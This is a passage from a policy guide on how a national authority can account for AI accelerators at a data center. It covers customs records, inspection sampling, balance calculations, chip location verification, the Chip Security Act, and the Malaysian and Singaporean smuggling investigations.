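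The codes also change. The next edition takes effect in January 2028 and, according to the WCO's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026), creates 428 subheadings and deletes 172. A ledger that spans that date will need a table matching old codes to new ones.

### From entries to chips

Suppose an entry lists 18 units of computing equipment. Without knowing the model, the official can't even estimate the number of accelerators.

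| What the 18 units are | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Ordinary two-socket servers | 0 |
| Trays for a GB300 NVL72 | 72 |
| Servers with eight H100s | 144 |
| Complete GB300 NVL72 racks | 1,296 |

The invoice and the packing list usually settle the question. The official finds the model or part number of each item, looks up how many accelerators that configuration contains, and multiplies:

> Accelerators = items on the packing list × accelerators per item

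The configuration matters as much as the model name, because manufacturers may sell one chassis with four accelerators, eight or none. If it is unclear from the papers whether each of 50 servers has four accelerators or eight, the ledger should show a range of 200 to 400 until someone finds out. The word "GPU" can also be ambiguous. Wang notes that both sides in the Atlas case used it for the chip and also for the whole board, and some boards hold several chips.

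Importers sometimes ship the chassis and the accelerators separately. To avoid counting accelerators twice, the official should record them when they arrive and enter an empty chassis as zero. This requires paperwork that shows whether a chassis is empty. In SambaNova's case, the ruling alone doesn't establish whether the accelerators were inside.

### Checking entries against other records

Declared value per kilogram can help distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. At 2025 prices, a server with eight H100s should be worth at least $250,000. Nvidia's own version weighs about 130 kilograms, so it is worth nearly $2,000 a kilogram. An ordinary rack server might cost $10,000 and weigh 20 kilograms, or $500 a kilogram. Loose accelerator boards would stand out far more, at around $30,000 for a kilogram or two. A smuggler who lies about the contents can also lie about the price, but weight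 is harder to fake because airlines need to know how heavy their cargo is.

Partner countries' export figures can reveal gaps in a country's import records. If Taiwan reports selling $300 million of goods under code 8471.50 to a country whose own records show $200 million, the official should look for missing entries. Such a difference can have many innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values don't, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January. Routing goods through a third country causes larger differences. A manufacturer assembled the GB300 rack in Mexico from Taiwanese trays, and US customs ruled that the rack's origin was still Taiwan. Mexico's figures would show an export to the US, but an American official who searched by origin would find the rack under Taiwan. World trade figures would also count the trays twice under the same code,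 first when they were shipped to Mexico and again as part of the finished rack.

A manufacturer's shipping list, which gives the servers' serial numbers, is the best document for the later physical count because an inspector can compare it with the labels in the racks. A small state can't compel a foreign manufacturer to hand over the list, but it can require the importer to supply it and then ask the manufacturer to confirm a sample. Confirmation matters because an importer could hide servers by deleting lines from the list.

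**Free-zone and transit records.** Import statistics may leave out goods passing through the country on their way elsewhere, as well as goods in a free zone, an area where they can stay without going through ordinary import procedures. An official who reads only import entries could therefore miss a full warehouse, or even a data center built inside a zone. Adding the zone's records can lead the official to count the same goods twice. The Nvidia cards in the Atlas case first entered a foreign trade zone and then entered the US market under separate entries, so the same cards had two sets of records. Serial numbers are the surest way to match the two sets.

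### Using a language model to sort trade codes

*Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, takes a much broader approach to the same data. Waugh used a large language model to decide which ten-digit American trade codes belong to AI infrastructure. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) describes the procedure. Waugh had the model compare each code with information from an industry classification and rate its relevance to AI as high, medium or low. The model made 18,364 decisions, each with a written explanation. It rated 645 codes as highly relevant, including the one for refined copper cathodes.

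By this measure, the US imported $379 billion of AI-related goods in 2025, or 23 percent of all its imports. That was 73 percent more than in 2023, while other imports grew by about 3 percent. Only about half of the AI-related trade is computer hardware, according to Waugh's paper, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How AI Boosts International Trade* (2026). The rest is electrical equipment, networking, cooling and specialty materials. Taiwan and Mexico each supplied about a quarter of the total.

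Waugh repeated the exercise with differently worded prompts and with a coarser method that used no language model, and got similar results. The growth figures therefore don't depend much on the prompt's wording. The similar results are weaker evidence that the model rated any particular code correctly. The larger problem for counting accelerators is that the method classifies whole codes rather than individual shipments, so it can't separate AI servers from the other machines under 8471.50. Waugh also believes that some of the trade with Mexico comes from supply chains that cross the border several times, in which case the dollar totals count some components more than once.

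A national authority could still use such a list to find construction projects. If a company that has declared no data center imports large transformers, chillers and network switches within a few months, the authority should ask what it is building. This would work best in a small economy, where one large project stands out in the monthly import figures.

Software can also read the free-text descriptions on individual entries. *Automatic Product Classification in International Trade* (2023) tested several algorithms on descriptions of agricultural products. In *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends that American export-control officials try language models on a similar task, which it considers cheap and well defined. A model could sort thousands of vague but honest descriptions faster than a clerk, but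 a false description could mislead the model too.

### Malaysia's permits and the airport seizures

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, began requiring permits for all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The order, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), doesn't cover imports, so it would give an authority no special record of 1,000 servers that arrive for a Malaysian data center and stay there.

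The directive is also worded more narrowly than the announcement. It requires 30 days' notice from anyone who knows or has reason to suspect that the chips will serve activities connected with weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that this leaves unclear how closely officials will examine exports for ordinary commercial AI. But the directive isn't limited to American chips. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* is broader in practice, because it calls for an assessment form from anyone exporting or transiting a chip above the technical limits.

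The main limit is a "total processing performance" of 4,800, which an official can check from a data sheet:

> Total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits
>
> H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

An H100 scores more than three times the limit of 4,800. Some chips below the limit are also covered if they have enough performance for their area. The official must use the chip's speed for ordinary calculations, because data sheets often advertise a speed twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip many zeros. A server is covered if any chip inside it is covered.

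The form has fields for most of what a customs entry leaves out, including the chip model, manufacturer, quantity, end user, final destination and air waybill number. A country could use almost the same form to collect this information about imports. Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization (WTO) of the control in July 2026. The WTO's database lists the goods by name and gives the tariff line as "00", according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), so a search by HS code wouldn't find them.

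On June 5, 2026, customs officers inspecting cargo in the free zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips. The shipping papers described the servers as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit stop on the way to another Asian country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) reported that the shipment had no permit. Customs valued it at 52.9 million ringgit.

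This case required someone who could recognize complete AI servers in a crate of "components" and who knew that the permit rule applies inside free zones. Inspectors also need to look inside the machines. Five days later, customs found 4,760 cartridges of vape liquid hidden in processor casings.

On October 15, officers at the same airport found another 30 servers, also on their way to another Asian country without a permit. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) gives their value as 49.5 million ringgit and the false description as "electronic components". Customs suspected the network behind the June shipment and linked it to at least five cases. A search for the exact wording used in June would have missed the October shipment. A better search would look for the same forwarders, routes and company addresses, along with weights and values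 that don't fit the description. Connecting cases this way is police and customs intelligence work, and an engineer would need help with it.

The two seizures also show that the number of servers is an unreliable measure of the number of accelerators. The June machines were worth about 735,000 ringgit each and the October ones 1.65 million, or roughly $180,000 and $400,000 at the exchange rate in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Eight H100s cost $250,000 in 2025, which is between the two values. The machines could differ in their chips, in the number of chips or in both. If each server held eight accelerators, the totals would be 576 in June and 240 in October, but the press reports don't give the configuration, so neither total should be entered in a ledger.

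Customs declined to give details of either investigation. A tip-off, a data check or a routine inspection could have led officers to the crates, and nobody knows how many similar shipments got through. The published values don't show how officers found the crates, because those values may differ from what the shippers declared.

### The example site's ledger

The official asks customs for every entry under 8471.50, 8471.80, 8471.90 and 8473.30 that names the site's operator, the foreign owner, a tenant or one of their freight forwarders. Customs returns six records, including one from a free zone. The official then obtains the invoices and packing lists.

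| Record | As filed | What the documents show | Servers with eight H100s | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8471.50, 600 "servers" | 600 AI servers | 600 | 4,800 |
| B | 8471.50, 80 "rack systems" | 80 racks with four AI servers each | 320 | 2,560 |
| C | 8471.90, 120 "rack servers" | 120 AI servers | 120 | 960 |
| D | 8473.30, 60 "computer parts" | 60 AI servers | 60 | 480 |
| E | 8471.50, 250 "servers" | Storage and web servers without accelerators | 0 | 0 |
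| F | Free-zone arrival, 120 "servers" | Same serial numbers as C | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **1,100** | **8,800** |

Record D is the one the official might most easily have skipped. Its 60 "parts" weigh 7,800 kilograms and are worth $15 million in total. That is 130 kilograms and $250,000 each, which fits a complete AI server, and the packing list confirms that they are complete servers.

Simply multiplying unit counts by eight accelerators would have given misleading totals. Records A, B and E list 930 units under 8471.50, which would make 7,440 accelerators, 752 fewer than the operator declared. All six records together list 1,230 units, which would make 9,840 accelerators, an apparent excess of 1,648. An official who mistook the racks in record B for single servers would miss 240 servers, or 1,920 accelerators. Mistaking the ordinary servers in record E for AI servers would add 2,000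 accelerators that don't exist.

The operator declared 1,024 servers, 76 fewer than the 1,100 in the ledger. Those 76 servers contain 608 accelerators. Before raising this with the operator, the official checks export and transit records for machines that have left the country and finds none. The ledger proves only that the servers arrived. Some of the 76 could be spares in a warehouse or machines the owner installed at another site, and a few may have gone back to the manufacturer for repair without a proper export entry.

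Each line of the ledger should list the entry number, the documents, the serial numbers and the name of the official who made the conversion. If the operator later produces a corrected invoice, a colleague can change that line without rebuilding the total.

### The background the task needs

A customs classification specialist or an experienced customs broker could do most of this work. Both would know how importers choose codes, which documents importers have to keep, and how a free-zone record relates to an import entry. They probably wouldn't know offhand whether a part number means four accelerators or eight, but someone who has bought or installed servers for a university or a bank could help with that. A few days of that person's time each month may be enough, because the same models will keep coming up.

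The analyst also needs to match company names with different spellings, remove duplicate records and spot unusual prices per kilogram, all of which can be done in a spreadsheet or a simple database. For suspected smuggling, the authority needs a contact in customs intelligence who can trace freight forwarders and have a shipment stopped before it leaves.

Customs laws often keep individual entries confidential, so the authority would need a legal right to see them and the supporting invoices and packing lists. That right should explicitly cover free zones and transit cargo, because an authority without access to those records could have missed both Malaysian shipments entirely.

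## Counting accelerators on site and reconciling the totals

The import ledger for the example site lists 1,100 servers, but the operator declared 1,024. Someone has to visit the building to count the servers there. The visit also gives the authority a list of serial numbers, each recorded with a place and a date, which the next inspector can check.

### An inspection from start to finish

The team should first ask for the operator's inventory, which should list each server's serial number, rack position and condition, along with the serial numbers of the accelerators inside. Operators usually keep such a list for repairs and warranty claims. The team should take a copy on arrival, because the operator could otherwise revise the list during the visit to match what the inspectors find. Short notice also helps, because an operator could move several racks out of a building in a week but probably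 not in a few hours.

The inspectors then walk the rows with the floor plan, which should show the 256 racks of declared servers. They note whether each rack holds AI servers, storage, network equipment or nothing. They also open the rooms labeled as offices or workshops, and follow any power cables that lead somewhere not on the plan.

Next, they scan the barcode on every server. At a minute each, 1,024 servers take about 17 hours, so two people with scanners could finish in a long day. A third person checks each scan against the inventory as it comes in, while the team still has access to the machines.

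Spare and broken accelerators need a separate count. A site with 8,192 accelerators will nearly always have a few in a repair store or on their way back to the manufacturer. The team counts the loose boards and asks for a shipping receipt for each board reported as returned. A replacement board has a different serial number, so the team must record in the ledger that the old board has left and the new one has arrived.

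Before leaving, the team puts numbered, tamper-evident seals on equipment that shouldn't change between visits, such as servers in storage. Seals on running servers would obstruct repairs, so the team photographs those racks instead. Scher and Thiergart describe the same approach for international inspectors, who would establish where the chips are at one point in time and then monitor them. Their cameras would mainly serve to make sure that declared chips don't leave.

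Inspectors return on a date the operator can't predict, check the seal numbers, compare the racks with the photographs and scan a new sample. If an owner has two sites in the country, separate teams should count both on the same day, so no server can appear in both totals.

Most of this work is ordinary stock auditing, familiar to an accountant who has counted goods in warehouses. The team also needs a data center technician who can recognize accelerator models, open a server without damaging it and judge whether the operator's explanations are plausible.

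### Why labels and software readings must agree

A label proves only that a case with that label is in the rack. The case may have no accelerators inside, and anyone can print another label. The accelerators have their own labels, but these are often under heat sinks, so an inspector has to shut the server down and open it to read them.

Checking a server's contents through software is quicker than opening the case. Each server has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians list the server's components remotely. Nvidia's driver software also includes a command that prints the serial number of every accelerator it finds. An empty case can't produce these readings, but they reach the inspector through a network and a screen that the operator controls, so they could come from a machine in another building or from a saved file.

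If the two sources agree, the operator would have had to falsify both to deceive the inspector. The team can also match the two on the spot using the locator light that servers commonly have, which technicians switch on remotely to find a machine. One inspector picks a server on the screen and has its light switched on, and a colleague in the hall checks which server lights up.

Most mismatches will have dull explanations, and the team should look for those first.

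| What the team finds | Likely innocent cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Label in the rack, no software reading | The server is off or broken | Start it or open it |
| Software reading, no label where the inventory places it | A technician moved the server | Switch on the locator light |
| Label and software give different serial numbers | A repair replaced the main board | Ask for the repair record |
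| Seven accelerators instead of eight | One failed and a technician removed it | Find the eighth in the repair store |

The last row is a reason to keep the final accounts in accelerators, even if inspectors find servers easier to count.

### The balance

Once the count is complete, the authority compares it with the ledger:

> Unaccounted-for balance = opening stock + imports − exports − scrapped − counted

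Opening stock is the last verified count, or zero for a new site. For a single building, imports include machines from elsewhere in the country, and exports include machines sent to another domestic site. Scrapped machines are subtracted from the balance only if someone has evidence that they were destroyed.

The method comes from nuclear material accounting, where inspectors call the balance "material unaccounted for". Plants handle uranium and plutonium as powders and liquids, which nobody can weigh perfectly, so a small balance is normal. Servers are whole objects, so a balance of even one server means a record is wrong or a machine is missing.

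The result can also be negative if inspectors count more machines than the records account for, and the authority should then suspect an import that customs never recorded. A balance of zero is reassuring but not conclusive, because a server imported without a record and kept in a hidden room would appear in neither the ledger nor the count.

At the example site, the team scans 1,024 servers, exactly the number the operator declared. The site is new, so the first calculation is short:

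> 0 + 1,100 − 0 − 0 − 1,024 = 76 servers

When the official asks about the 76 machines, the operator produces export permits for 40 of them. The official hadn't found these exports earlier because a leasing company had filed the entries, and the official hadn't searched for its name. A permit only allows an export, so the official also looks for proof that the machines left, checks their serial numbers against the ledger and asks customs in the destination country whether they arrived. The results of all three checks agree with the permits.

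The operator says another 12 are in a rented warehouse. Inspectors open the crates there, find eight accelerators in each server and reseal the crates. The remaining 24 are unexplained.

| | Servers | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0 | 0 |
| Imports | 1,100 | 8,800 |
| Exports with permits | −40 | −320 |
| Scrapped | 0 | 0 |
| Counted in the racks | −1,024 | −8,192 |
| Counted in the warehouse | −12 | −96 |
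| **Unaccounted for** | **24** | **192** |

The 24 servers would have cost about $6 million at 2025 prices. They would fit in six racks and need less than 300 kW of IT power, which is below the level at which EU energy reporting begins. But their 192 H100s are 12 times the threshold in the 2025 draft agreement, so they would be a serious matter on their own under those rules.

The authority now has 24 serial numbers to trace. It starts with the delivery receipts, because servers that never reached the site call for a different inquiry from servers that arrived and then left. A missing document or a single theft is more likely if all 24 came in one shipment, but if they came from several, someone may have picked them out. The authority also asks the manufacturer whether anyone has made a warranty claim or requested technical support for the servers, since either might reveal where they are.

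Meanwhile, the authority sends the operator a written question with a deadline, and inspectors visit the owner's other premises. If the answers don't account for the machines, the authority passes the serial numbers to the police and customs. Its report to an international inspectorate should state that 24 servers remain unaccounted for, list the steps taken and leave out any guess about theft or diversion. The operator should also amend its declaration to include the 12 servers in the warehouse, because surplus chips count as working ones under the draft agreement.

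### How many servers to open

The team can scan every label at this site, but it can't open every server. At half an hour each, that would take more than 500 hours, and shutting down one server can interrupt a job that is running on hundreds. The team therefore opens a random sample. This formula gives its size:

> n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

- n is the number of servers to open.
- N is the number of servers on the operator's list.
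- d is the number of false entries that the team wants to be able to detect, such as servers with no accelerators inside.
- β (beta) is the acceptable chance of missing all of them, which is 0.05 if the team wants a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

A random sample of n servers misses any particular false entry with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance of missing all d false entries is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. When d is more than one, the formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary, so the error is on the safe side.

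| False entries among 1,024 servers | Servers to open | Hours of work at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 51 (5 percent) | 58 | 29 |
| 24 | 120 | 60 |
| 10 | 265 | 133 |
| 2 | 795 | 398 |
| 1 | 973 | 487 |

The team needs about 58 checks to catch a 5 percent shortfall, but about 973, nearly the whole site, to catch a single false entry. The number of checks depends far more on the percentage missing than on the size of the site. At a data center ten times as large, the team could catch a 5 percent shortfall with about 60 checks.

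A random sample of 58 servers would probably reveal a shortfall of 51 servers (408 accelerators), but a clean result can still miss a smaller shortfall. The chance of catching 24 false entries, for example, is only about 75 percent. A second random sample of 58 on a later visit raises that to about 94 percent, if the false entries are still there. A small team may find two modest visits easier to arrange than one exhaustive visit.

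The inspectors must choose the servers themselves, after the operator has handed over the list. Looking for a sample of the listed servers can reveal entries for machines that don't exist. Because this won't reveal machines the operator left off the list, inspectors also need to pick racks on the floor and look for their contents on the list.

None of these checks would have revealed the 24 missing servers, which are neither on the operator's list nor in the building. The authority learned of them from an independent record of imports.

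### Checking a chip's location from a distance

The number of chips diverted worldwide is uncertain. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher Tavenner interviews, explains that indictments and journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. To estimate the total with a statistical model, researchers then have to assume how much smuggling remains hidden. The total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times if 90 percent is.

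American interest in tracking chips remotely comes from this problem. The leading method, ping-based or delay-based location verification, uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer called a landmark server sends a message to the chip. The chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes:

> Maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

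Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a signal from a landmark server in Singapore reaches a chip and returns within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away and can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but no signal can travel faster than light. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore describes the method as hard to fake, though much less precise than GPS.

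*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the options on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only ping-based checks and physical inspections meet all four. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and GPS fall short on security. CSET recommends a central ping-based system, with inspectors following up on its leads.

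IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, while CSET calls the cost of its own proposal "feasible but non-trivial". Tavenner reports that the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

That result may not apply to a small national authority. CSET asked how the US could police chips around the world, but a small state's inspectors might only have to drive across town. They would visit anyway to check meters and records.

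Pings also miss some of the most important machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that delay-based checks offer limited visibility while chips are being shipped or warehoused, before they are installed. The 12 servers in the example site's warehouse would not reply. The 24 missing servers might reply if someone has connected them, and their rough location would be a valuable lead. A missing reply would prove little, since the machines could be off, offline or in a crate. Avellar suggests using pings for initial detection, then sending inspectors or arranging a video check when something looks wrong.

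Pinging a chip to check its location is also less useful in a small country. Moving a chip 20 kilometers across the border would add only about 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. A ping could show that a chip hasn't gone to another continent, but not that it is still in the right building.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by its key, which could be stolen. Their prototype recognized up to 100 percent of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests.

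An authority can know exactly where a chip is without knowing who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. An authority still has to know where a machine is to find out who uses it, so the article goes too far in treating this limitation as a reason to reject tracking.

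### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would require exporters to use some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original idea as putting "chip security mechanisms" into high-performance AI chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

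The committee's version accepts several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund note that audits would suit data centers with no outside network connection, where a ping can't reach the chips. The Commerce Department would choose among the options.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits. Rehman is right that predictable inspections give an operator time to move chips. Rehman also notes that Commerce would have a year after enactment to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill, and that stronger ones could take about four years. The bill would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and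 end user.

Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's staff saying in private that they could do it. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

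In mid-November 2026, negotiators were still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defense bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December. If the bill passes, reports of suspected diversion will go to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. A small country that hosts the chips would need its own arrangement with Washington to see those reports.

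### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with subsidiaries in several neighboring countries, shows how hard it is to reconcile totals when one group's hardware crosses borders. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department put it and six other companies on a trade blacklist (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The official rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the rule doesn't state that any diversion occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

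Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang*, describes the suspected offenses as possible false declarations about server purchases. The authorities found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed director, had committed such offenses, according to *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026). They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

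Bloomberg has since reported that two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang (carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). Bloomberg's report is not an official finding. Investigators could use serial numbers from the Shanghai machines to check whether a Southeast Asian buyer had ever owned them.

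The 917 servers belong to a separate Singaporean case, although the Tom's Hardware headline *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* combines the two. Police allege that two firms, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, obtained the servers from the company Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025 (EconoTimes, *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case*, 2026). A director of Superphi faces 41 charges connected with fraud by false representation (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026) and is the fifth person charged in the wider case (Tan, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, 2026).

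A court has yet to rule on these charges, and the number of accelerators is unknown. Preliminary investigations in the wider case found that Dell and Super Micro servers, "possibly embedded" with Nvidia chips, had gone to Singapore-based companies and then to Malaysia (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026).

Malaysia's statements show how easily the public can misread an inspection. On November 10, the trade minister said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later, the ministry clarified that its visits to data centers where Speedmatrix is a tenant were regular monitoring and "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared" (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). Finding the expected servers during a visit shows only that those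 servers were there that day. To learn whether others left the country earlier, inspectors would need to check export records, which the ministry said it was doing with customs.

Since April 2025, Malaysian police have also been looking into American allegations of chip diversion through the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The trade ministry is in the lead, and the central bank, tax office, communications regulator and customs are also involved. On November 19, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review whether chips brought into or routed through the country had been lawfully re-exported (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

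Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to inventory all its GPUs and check its compliance with export controls, Cheong reported in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (2026). The company says it has also cooperated with American inspections. An inventory would supply the "counted" term of the balance. To complete the calculation, the lawyers, or whoever reviews their work, would need the suppliers' delivery records as well as the company's own list of purchases.

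Internal records that Reuters reviewed suggest how messy the other terms could be. They cover 110 entries worth about $13.3 billion, including orders for 2,362 servers with H100s and 2,248 with H200s, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Reuters couldn't establish which transactions went through or who ultimately used all the equipment.

Adding up these entries would produce a badly wrong total. An equipment purchase and a contract to supply computing to a customer both list the number 2,248, so they may well describe the same machines. One order changed from 816 servers to 818. The units are also unclear. An order for 249 "computing modules" works out to about $3.2 million each, which suggests complete racks with 72 GPUs. The customer contract for 2,248 "modules" works out to only about $200,000 each. The records also list an internal agreement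 for 200 servers, and a transfer between subsidiaries could appear as an export in one country and an import in another.

No country in the region could reconcile the totals alone. Malaysia could count the hardware in its data centers and Singapore could examine contracts signed there, but a server that moved between the two countries would remain unexplained in one country's records until their authorities compared serial numbers.

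## Finding out who uses the machines in a cloud data center

Inspectors have found the example site's 1,024 declared servers in their racks, but a foreign company owns them, and its tenants may be running their jobs from another continent. The authority needs contracts, payment records and computer logs to trace the jobs on the accelerators to the people who start them. Some of those records may be abroad, and others may not exist because no law required anyone to keep them.

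### The parties between a building and a training run

As many as six parties can stand between the two, and each usually knows only its own neighbors.

| Party | Role | What it can usually tell an official |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Owns the building and supplies power and cooling | Who rents which rooms or racks |
| Hardware owner | Buys or leases the servers | Serial numbers, and who runs the machines |
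| Cloud operator | Runs the servers and sells access to them | Which customer had which servers, and when |
| Reseller | Buys access in bulk and sells it on | The names of its own customers |
| Tenant | Rents space, machines or computing time | Its staff, its projects and anyone it works for |
| Tenant's customer | Pays the tenant for a model or a service | What the work was for |

One company often fills several of these roles. At the example site, the same company is landlord and cloud operator, and one of its tenants is a reseller. The official should write down the legal name of the company in each role before asking anyone about a job. A landlord who names the company on the lease has answered truthfully, even if that company only owns the hardware and has never run a job on it.

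### What the operator can see

In colocation, the customer brings its own servers and rents space, power and cooling. The operator can see how much power each rack draws, which customers' staff entered the building and which network cables it connected for each customer. The operator has no account on the servers and may not know whether a rack contains accelerators.

A bare-metal customer rents whole servers and installs its own software on them. The operator knows which servers the customer has and for how long. It can often read their temperature, power use and component list through the management controller, and its network switches count the data going in and out. But it can't see which programs are running or who logs in. If the customer gives another company a password, the operator probably won't notice.

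Virtual machines are software copies of a computer, and several can share one physical server. The operator's software creates them, so it records when each one started and stopped and how many accelerators it had. Someone training a large model will usually take all eight accelerators in a server, and the operator then sees about as much as it would with bare metal. The operator could sometimes read a virtual machine's memory, but that would expose customer data that the authority doesn't need to identify the customer.

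With a managed service, the customer submits a job to the operator's platform, which finds free accelerators and runs it. The platform has to track the customer's account, the number of accelerators and the start and end times to do this, so these are the easiest jobs to audit.

Lawyers tend to use different terms, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Infrastructure as a service covers rented bare metal and virtual machines, platform as a service covers managed platforms, and software as a service covers finished applications such as a chatbot. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that a law limited to infrastructure as a service would miss a customer who trains the same model on a managed platform. Colocation fits none of the three terms, because the customer brings its own machines. A small country would do better to apply its reporting duty to any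 arrangement that gives someone the use of accelerators.

The network can reveal links between tenants that don't appear in their contracts. Operators keep tenants apart by dividing the network into partitions, and a server can normally exchange data only with others in its own partition. If two tenants with different names share a partition, they may be the same customer, or at least partners. Traffic counters don't reveal what the data is, but they can show that 100 servers are exchanging large amounts of it all day, which suggests one big job.

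### The records to request

| Record | Question it answers | Where the trail can end |
|---|---|---|
| Leases and service contracts | Who rented how many machines, and may they sublet them? | At a shell company, or a reseller |
| Beneficial ownership records | Which people own or control the tenant? | At an offshore holding company |
| Bills and payments | How many hours did the operator sell, and who paid? | At a payment agent, or a reserved block that nobody itemizes |
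| Job-scheduler logs | Which account ran a job, on which machines, and when? | At a shared account, or a tenant that runs its own scheduler |
| Network allocation records | Which servers can work together, and from which addresses do users connect? | At a private network that hides the user's location |
| Identity checks | Who opened the account, and what proof did they give? | At a local director who signs for someone else |

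A job scheduler is the program that decides which job runs on which machines. The operator has the scheduler's logs on a managed service, but a tenant on bare metal usually runs its own scheduler. The official then has to ask the tenant for the logs, which a foreign tenant may keep on a computer in its home country.

The official should start with the machines, picking a day and asking the operator to assign every server on the verified inventory to a customer, to the operator itself or to nobody. This produces a complete list, whereas a list of customers leaves out anyone the operator forgot or preferred not to mention. The official then checks each name against the contract, the payment records and the ownership file. If the company that pays isn't the company that signed, the official should ask how the two are related.

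Working out who owns a tenant can take some arithmetic. If a person owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns half of the tenant, that person's indirect share is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. Many registers list only people with more than 25 percent, so five partners with 20 percent each would not appear. Someone can also control a company without owning any shares, through a loan or a right to appoint its directors.

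In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal described a case that a superficial check would have missed. That March, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of data for training an AI model in their luggage. Their employer, a Chinese company, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. It had first signed through a subsidiary in Singapore. When suppliers began to check their customers more closely, it set up a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as the parent.

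An official who checked only the directors' passports would have recorded the customer as Malaysian. Monitoring for large data transfers from China wouldn't have helped, because people flew the data in on drives. The visitor log might have helped, since someone had to get the drives to the servers. The ownership file might have helped too, if the official had insisted on knowing who was behind the offshore parent. It wasn't obvious whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, and the country's trade ministry responded to the report by checking.

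### Malaysia's missing register

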